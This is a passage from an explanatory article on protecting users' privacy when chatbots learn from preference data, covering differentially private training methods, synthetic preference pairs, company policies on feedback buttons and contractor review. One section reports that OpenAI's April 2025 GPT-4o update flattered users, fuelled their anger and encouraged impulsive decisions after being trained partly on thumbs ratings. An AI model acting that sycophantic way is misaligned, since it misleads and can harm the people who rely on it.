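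Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed a method that benefits from more choices per person. It averages the gradients over all of a person's choices, which evens out random variation, so most people's averages should be close together. A private test checks whether they are, and training stops if they aren't. Otherwise, the method drops most of the outliers and adds noise in proportion to the distance between the remaining averages. That distance shrinks as people contribute more choices, whereas ordinary clipping scales the noise to a fixed maximum gradient length.

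The team tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 compared the final policy's summaries with those from the supervised model used as its starting point. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy won 63% of comparisons at $\varepsilon=8$ but 39% at $\varepsilon=3$. At $\varepsilon=3$, every private method they tried won less than 50%, so training on the choices made the summaries worse.

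The method usually needed less noise than DP-SGD with per-user clipping. With 50 choices per person, its effective noise was 0.19 at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 0.75 for DP-SGD. At $\varepsilon=1$, the two were almost equal, at 2.43 and 2.40.

This guarantee covers only the choices. Zhang, Lei and colleagues assume that the prompts and answers are public, so their method could hide the investment advisers' preferences but not Dana's email.

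### Training on synthetic pairs

A company can also use private preference models to create new training data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* introduces DPPrefSyn for this purpose. The method first converts each private prompt and answer into a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's, and privately compresses the result to 20 numbers. A private clustering algorithm then groups pairs that reflect similar tastes, and DP-SGD trains a small linear preference model for each group.

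Next, a language model writes five answers to each prompt in a public set. For each prompt, the method picks a preference model at random, with a higher chance of picking one for a larger group. That model scores the answers, and the highest and lowest scoring become a synthetic pair. The company can use these pairs with any training method, including DPO, because the policy trains only on public prompts and newly written answers.

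On the Anthropic conversations at $\varepsilon=2$, a model trained on synthetic pairs won 56.5% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4o. Private training on the real pairs achieved 37.0%. Training on the real pairs without privacy protection achieved 38.7%, so the noise added in private training can't explain the gap.

Much of the gain comes from imitating answers written by a better model. Supervised training on the synthetic answers alone reached 55.2%, and adding the preference comparisons raised that by 1.3 points. The choice of writing model also mattered when the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on another set of chats at $\varepsilon=4$. Synthetic pairs written by a Qwen model gave a win rate of 60.3%, but pairs written by a Llama model gave 42.3%, below the 45.8% from private training on real pairs. The paper reports that its method still beats private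 training on real data when both use the same prompts or the same writing model.

The membership results are more useful for judging the ranking route. The researchers used Feng and colleagues' attack to test whether the finished policies revealed which private pairs the company had used. The ranges cover two different writers.

| Policy | Real pairs, no noise | Real pairs, $\varepsilon=4$ | Synthetic pairs, no noise | Synthetic pairs, $\varepsilon=4$ |
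|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50–0.51 |

On real pairs, noise lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.08. On synthetic pairs, the attack was close to guessing even without noise. In this test, keeping the private text out of the policy's training protected membership far better than noise did. But the preference models were tiny, with 20 inputs each, and a larger one could pass on more private information. As with PPO, the attack may also be a poor fit for a policy that never trained on the recorded answers. Without noise, there is no guarantee against a different attack.

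### Private prompts in reinforcement learning

Some companies will still want to reuse private prompts for reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues published a method for this in October 2026. They developed it for RLVR, where an automatic check replaces the preference model and the prompts are the main thing to protect.

Zhao and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. They combine the gradients of all the answers to a prompt and then clip the result once, so a prompt can change the summed gradient by at most the clipping threshold $C$, however many answers the policy generates. Clipping each answer's gradient separately would protect the prompt poorly, because removing a prompt with eight answers could change the sum by $8C$.

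A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained at $\varepsilon=8$ improved from 49.1% to 51.6% accuracy on MATH (competition problems) and from 70.7% to 74.3% on GSM8K (school maths problems). A control run with the same noise but no reward signal stayed close to the starting accuracy. About half of the gain on MATH came from putting answers in the required format.

In separate runs without privacy, the gains were 3.0 and 4.0 points, so privacy reduced the gains only slightly on these two tasks. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, where there was more to learn, the private model gained less than half as much as the non-private one. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 1 in an earlier set of runs reduced accuracy on MATH by about 0.6 points, which suggests that a much stronger guarantee may be practical for some tasks.

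Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy on the maths tasks more than imitation did at the same $\varepsilon$. Training the model to imitate correct solutions left its accuracy almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the tokens in a long solution are intermediate steps, so little of the clipped gradient improves the final answer. On the common-sense test, where the answers to imitate were only four tokens long, imitation did as well as reinforcement learning.

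The experiments didn't include a preference model, but the proof allows any scoring rule that treats each prompt separately. A company could therefore replace the automatic check with a privately trained preference model. If Dana's record went into both stages, the privacy losses would add up, so $\varepsilon=1$ for the preference model and $\varepsilon=8$ for reinforcement learning would total 9.

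Zhao and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to individual prompts rather than to people. It also doesn't cover the trial runs used to choose the training settings, so a company that tunes those settings on private data needs to count the privacy loss from those runs too.

### Privacy from the policy's own randomness

A chatbot normally samples its answers at random, and this randomness can provide some privacy without added noise. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, observe that the optimal policy under a KL penalty has almost the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. Both pick an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its score, but the optimal policy also weights each option by its probability under the reference model.

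Let $r$ be the scores when the preference data include Dana's record, and $r'$ the scores when they don't. Suppose her record changes the score of any answer by at most $\Delta$, and the reference model is the same in both cases. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities for an answer is

$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{r'}(y\mid x)}=e^{(r(x,y)-r'(x,y))/\beta}\cdot\frac{Z_{r'}(x)}{Z_r(x)}$$

The first factor is at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, and each term in that average changes by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so the second factor has the same limit. Multiplying the two gives

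$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{r'}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{2\Delta/\beta}$$

The same argument works with $r$ and $r'$ swapped, so one sampled answer is differentially private with $\varepsilon=2\Delta/\beta$ and $\delta=0$. If $\beta=0.1$ and Dana's record changes scores by at most 0.01, then $\varepsilon=0.2$, and including her record makes any answer at most 22% more likely. This bound compares the policies a company would get with and without Dana's record, whereas the $e^{R/\beta}$ cap compares the policy with its starting model.

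The guarantee covers one answer at a time. For $k$ answers, $\varepsilon$ is $2k\Delta/\beta$, so 100 answers in this example would give $\varepsilon=20$. The bound offers no protection against an attacker who can read the policy's exact probabilities, because that attacker doesn't have to rely on random samples. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between a sampled answer and a released model.

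The larger difficulty is that nobody knows $\Delta$ for an ordinary neural preference model. It has to cover every prompt, every answer and any record that someone might add or remove. Retraining without Dana's record would show how much a few scores change, but it couldn't rule out a larger change elsewhere, such as in the score of an answer containing Dana's phone number. Neural training can also produce many different models from similar data, so a small change in the data could lead to a quite different one.

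Zhang, Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming linear scores and training data that cover the possible answers well enough. One can also calculate a limit for the kind of preference model that Cho and Sun use, with a single trainable layer. Suppose training adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the average loss and finds the exact minimum. Since each pair's gradient is at most $2L$, a standard result for convex problems says that replacing one of $n$ pairs moves the parameters by at most $4L/(\lambda n)$. Each score is the product of the parameters and a list of length at most $L$, so

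$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{4L^2}{\lambda n}$$

With $L=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and 32,000 pairs, $\Delta$ is at most 0.0125. At $\beta=0.1$, a single answer would then have $\varepsilon=0.25$.

The policy is rarely the exact optimum. If reinforcement learning stops early or settles on a different solution, the formula for $\pi_r$ no longer describes the policy, and the bound may not hold. A company could instead sample several answers from the reference model and choose one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The same calculation then applies to the choice among those answers, so the company would only need to know $\Delta$.

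## What companies collect when users rate answers

Noise added during training limits what a finished model can reveal about Dana, but by then the company already has her chat. Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each click rates one answer instead of comparing two, and a preference model can learn from these ratings too, as the one in the Google code study did. The click carries at most one bit of information, but under the current rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the conversation around it also goes to the company's training and review teams.

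### What a click sends

When someone rates an answer from Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, before using the chat, and may then train models on it. For Dana, this would remove the address she logs in with but not the name and number at the end of draft B. Anthropic doesn't combine the chat with the user's other conversations. It leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied their contents into the chat.

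OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of training. If they then rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

When a user rates an answer from the Gemini chatbot, Google can collect more than the rated conversation. Turning off Keep activity, Gemini's main privacy setting, normally keeps future chats out of training, but the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the questions and answers published with it make an exception for feedback. If a user with the setting off rates an answer, Google collects the rating and "context" that includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with uploads and data from connected apps. *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the Google page that explains the rating buttons, mentions only the associated conversation and its contents,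 so someone who reads just that page could underestimate how much data they share by rating an answer.

Suppose Dana has turned off Gemini's Keep activity setting. In the morning she uploads a letter from her neurologist and asks Gemini to explain it. In the afternoon she asks for an email to her manager and gives the second of two drafts a thumbs up. Her rating is only about the email, but Google's rules allow it to collect the letter too.

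| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary personal chats | If the user's setting allows it | Unless the user opts out | While Keep activity is on |
| What a rating sends | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The conversation, or up to 24 hours of chats if Keep activity is off |
| Does a rating override an opt-out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long the company keeps a rated chat | Up to five years | No fixed period given | Up to three years after review |

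Companies need some context, because a thumbs down is useless unless they know which answer it refers to and what the user asked. But they rarely need a whole day of chats to judge a single answer, such as an email.

A rating also makes the company keep the text much longer. With Keep activity off, Google normally stores a chat for 72 hours, but it can keep a reviewed chat for three years. Deleting Gemini history doesn't delete a chat that reviewers have already received, because Google has disconnected it from the user's account.

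Ratings are one of several exceptions. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may use content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, to improve its models even if the user has turned training off.

Work accounts usually have stricter defaults, but rating an answer can weaken those too. When a user of Anthropic's commercial products gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic also stores the entire conversation for up to five years, although it removes both the user's and the customer's ID before using it. An employee at Dana's epilepsy clinic could therefore send a patient's details to Anthropic by rating a summary. OpenAI is more cautious on its developer platform, where an organisation has to switch on feedback sharing before its members see the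 feedback button. Members can then choose whether to share the conversation up to that point.

### Which route the chats take

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside the chatbot because the company's written policies didn't mention AI training.

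Anthropic's place on this list is debatable. It used to train on chats only if users opted in. It then required existing users to choose a training setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The company describes this as a choice, while King and colleagues count it as a switch to opt-out. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. If Dana refuses training but then rates draft B, the company can keep that conversation for about five years instead of 30 days.

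The review found that only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers, from users' chats before training. Other companies may do this without saying so in their policies. OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets, and Anthropic promises in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* to use tools that "filter or obfuscate" sensitive data, but neither gives an error rate.

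Even if every name were removed, a company could still learn a lot about users from their chats. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of the review, gives the example that a company could infer a health problem from a user's request for heart-friendly recipes.

Dana can't tell from any of this whether a model will imitate her chat, learn to rank answers from it or practise on her prompt. King and colleagues tabulated the sources of training data that each company disclosed, and only Anthropic and Google clearly listed user feedback. OpenAI would now join them, based on its current help page. But feedback can enter training in several ways, and listing it as a source doesn't show which of them a company uses.

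Anthropic's policy on training data comes closest to describing the methods. According to Anthropic, human reviewers evaluate several responses to the same prompt, and separate fine-tuning gives the model examples of appropriate outputs, so the company uses both ranking and imitation. The policy lists conversations submitted as feedback among its sources of personal data. It allows Anthropic to use any of those sources at any stage, including pre-training, and to reuse the same material at other stages and for later models.

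OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides development into data preparation, pre-training, post-training and later evaluation. It lists users among the sources of information but does not specify which sources are used at which stage. Google reserves the right to use feedback to develop its "machine-learning technologies", a term that could cover any of the methods in this field.

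An outsider therefore can't assume that the most encouraging research results apply to a real chatbot. In the Google code study, the policy repeated less than 1% of the passages that only the preference model had trained on, but that figure doesn't apply to chats that the company also trains the policy to imitate. These companies may well keep rated chats out of that imitation training, but their published rules don't commit them to it, and users can't check.

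Google discloses that its reviewers assess Gemini's answers and suggest better ones, which the company uses to help its models respond better. It doesn't specify how, but the obvious use for a well-written answer is to train the model to imitate it. A reviewer who improves draft B would normally keep Dana's signature, since she asked for it. A chat collected with a rating could therefore end up as text for the policy to copy.

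### The people who read the chats

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. It reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't realise this.

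The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before the chats reach them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

OpenAI discloses on its help pages that authorised staff and outside service providers may read users' chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out, and that it may send selected portions out for data annotation. It logs access and requires privacy training. It also tells users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Dana can hardly follow this advice, because her request for later starts makes no sense without mentioning the drug.

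Human review can make training on rankings worse for privacy than training on transcripts. A company can fine-tune a model on a million transcripts without anyone reading them, though a careful one would check a sample. If contractors supply the rankings, they have to read every prompt and every candidate answer. InstructGPT was trained this way in 2022, and the leaked documents describe a much larger workforce doing similar work.

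Ratings from users could in principle avoid this, since Dana has already read her own drafts. But Google sends feedback and the associated conversations to specially trained teams, and says human review is necessary to address the problems users report. Under this policy, rating an answer makes it more likely that a stranger will read the chat.

This leak differs in kind from a chatbot repeating Dana's number. Contractors have a duty of confidentiality, and there are far fewer of them than users, but they can read personal details without any attack, just by opening the file. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the contractors shared with them.

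### Two systems that learned from reactions

Companies have also published results from preference models trained on what users do, without paid raters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots. The company derived labels automatically from people's interactions with the chatbots and trained a preference model on them. When a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote several replies and the system rejected those the model scored low.

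In tests of this method on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the average conversation grew by up to 70%. For a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, retention rose by more than 30%. The preference model evidently captured something that mattered to users. The method is a form of best-of-n, so it also caps how much more likely any reply can become.

But users didn't choose to give this feedback, so they couldn't withhold it by ignoring the rating buttons. If the training succeeds and people write 70% more in each conversation, a platform that stores its chats also collects correspondingly more about them and has more to protect.

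Meta used a more deliberate signal, the "Love" emoji reaction that users can attach to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers trained a preference model, P[Love], to predict how likely a reply is to receive one. Love reactions are rare but correlate with whether people keep using the product long term. When the team trained a policy partly on P[Love]'s scores, Love reactions rose 28% in live tests.

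The researchers also checked whether the scores could predict an update's effect before its release. Over ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. Because the sample is small, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still a strong relationship. The predicted rates rose and fell with the actual ones, but a high correlation doesn't show that they were accurate.

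The team suggests using P[Love] as a gate, where an update has to score well on it and on separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This could reveal far less about the users whose reactions trained P[Love] than reinforcement learning can, because a gate that only approves or rejects a finished update passes on at most one bit per decision. Ten decisions would reveal at most ten bits about all those users combined, less than a third of the information in one random phone number.

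The collection problem remains. P[Love] has to learn which replies people love in which conversations, so someone has to assemble those conversations first.

### What users' approval can't teach

Scores can only favour answers that the model writes. This protects Dana's phone number, but it also limits what a company can learn from her choices. Suppose a newly discovered interaction makes her epilepsy drug unsafe with a common painkiller, and she asks about the combination. If both drafts call it safe, she can pick the clearer one, but neither choice teaches the model that the combination is unsafe. A thumbs down isn't much better, because it marks the answer as bad without supplying the right one.

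More samples help if the model sometimes gets the answer right. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, 16 samples will include a correct answer only 1.6% of the time, and the preference model still has to rank that answer above the others. For a fact that isn't in the model's training data, the company needs some text that contains it. That text could come from a medical reference rather than from users. But if the correction exists only in a user's chat, the company has to train on something close to what the user wrote.

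Approval is also a poor measure of quality, since people may love a cheerful reply that is wrong. The Meta team warns that using P[Love] alone would put too much weight on a narrow dimension that mainly captures positive tone.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

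OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes in the update, not just the thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Results from its standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

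This account is unusual because it shows how user ratings entered training. In at least one update, ratings from ChatGPT's users steered the model through a reward. The account doesn't rule out that OpenAI also trained the model to imitate some of the same chats. The resulting flattery fits the theory of what scores pass on, since a model can learn a general habit like flattery from millions of clicks without storing anyone's words.

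A company that relies on its users' clicks risks rewarding flattery. Paid raters with written guidelines can correct for this, because they can mark down an answer that a user would have enjoyed. According to Cox, the contractors reading ChatGPT prompts were training the chatbot to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. This also shows users' conversations to more people.

### Voting without sending the message

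King and colleagues cite Apple as a company that doesn't train its AI systems on users' data. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (April 2025), Apple explained how it planned to learn from private messages without collecting them, in order to improve features such as email summaries. These features work badly if the messages used to develop them don't resemble real ones.

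Apple has a language model write a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30. It turns each message into an embedding that captures features such as language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device computes embeddings for a few of the owner's recent emails and finds the closest synthetic message. It sends back a vote with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's vote can reveal. Apple learns which synthetic messages are picked most often overall but not which one a particular device picked, and the emails stay on the device.

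The company can use the winning messages as training or test data, or refine them first. If the tennis invitation does well, the company can generate similar messages about football and run another vote.

One can see how the noise works in the simplest scheme of this kind, which extends the coin-flip method for a single choice to $k$ options. Apple's actual mechanism may differ. The device reports its true vote with probability

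$$p=\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+k-1}$$

and otherwise reports one of the other options at random. With 100 synthetic messages and $\varepsilon=4$, a device tells the truth only 36% of the time. If 100,000 devices take part, a message that none of them picked still receives about 650 votes by chance. A message that is the true choice of 5% of the devices receives about 2,400, so it stands out clearly even though any single vote is unreliable.

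This design prevents the leak that ranking still allows, because contractors never receive the emails. If Dana has an email about her epilepsy on her phone, the phone sends at most a noisy vote for an invented message about, say, asking for a change in working hours. Her name, number and diagnosis can't get into the training data this way unless Apple's model happens to invent them.

However, Apple learns less from the votes than it would from ratings, because they show what people write about but not which answers they like. Apple still needs another source of good summaries. And if the language model never writes a message like Dana's, the votes can't add one, just as users can rank only the answers they are shown.

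A chatbot on a company's servers is also harder to protect than email on a phone. The company has to receive Dana's prompt to answer it, so voting on the device couldn't hide the prompt from its servers, but it could remove the need to keep the prompt for years or show it to reviewers. For example, Dana's phone could compare her chat with synthetic prompts and send back only a noisy vote for the closest one. The company would then write two answers to each winning prompt and ask volunteers to choose between them. But it wouldn't learn what Dana thought of draft B, which was why it asked her to rate it.
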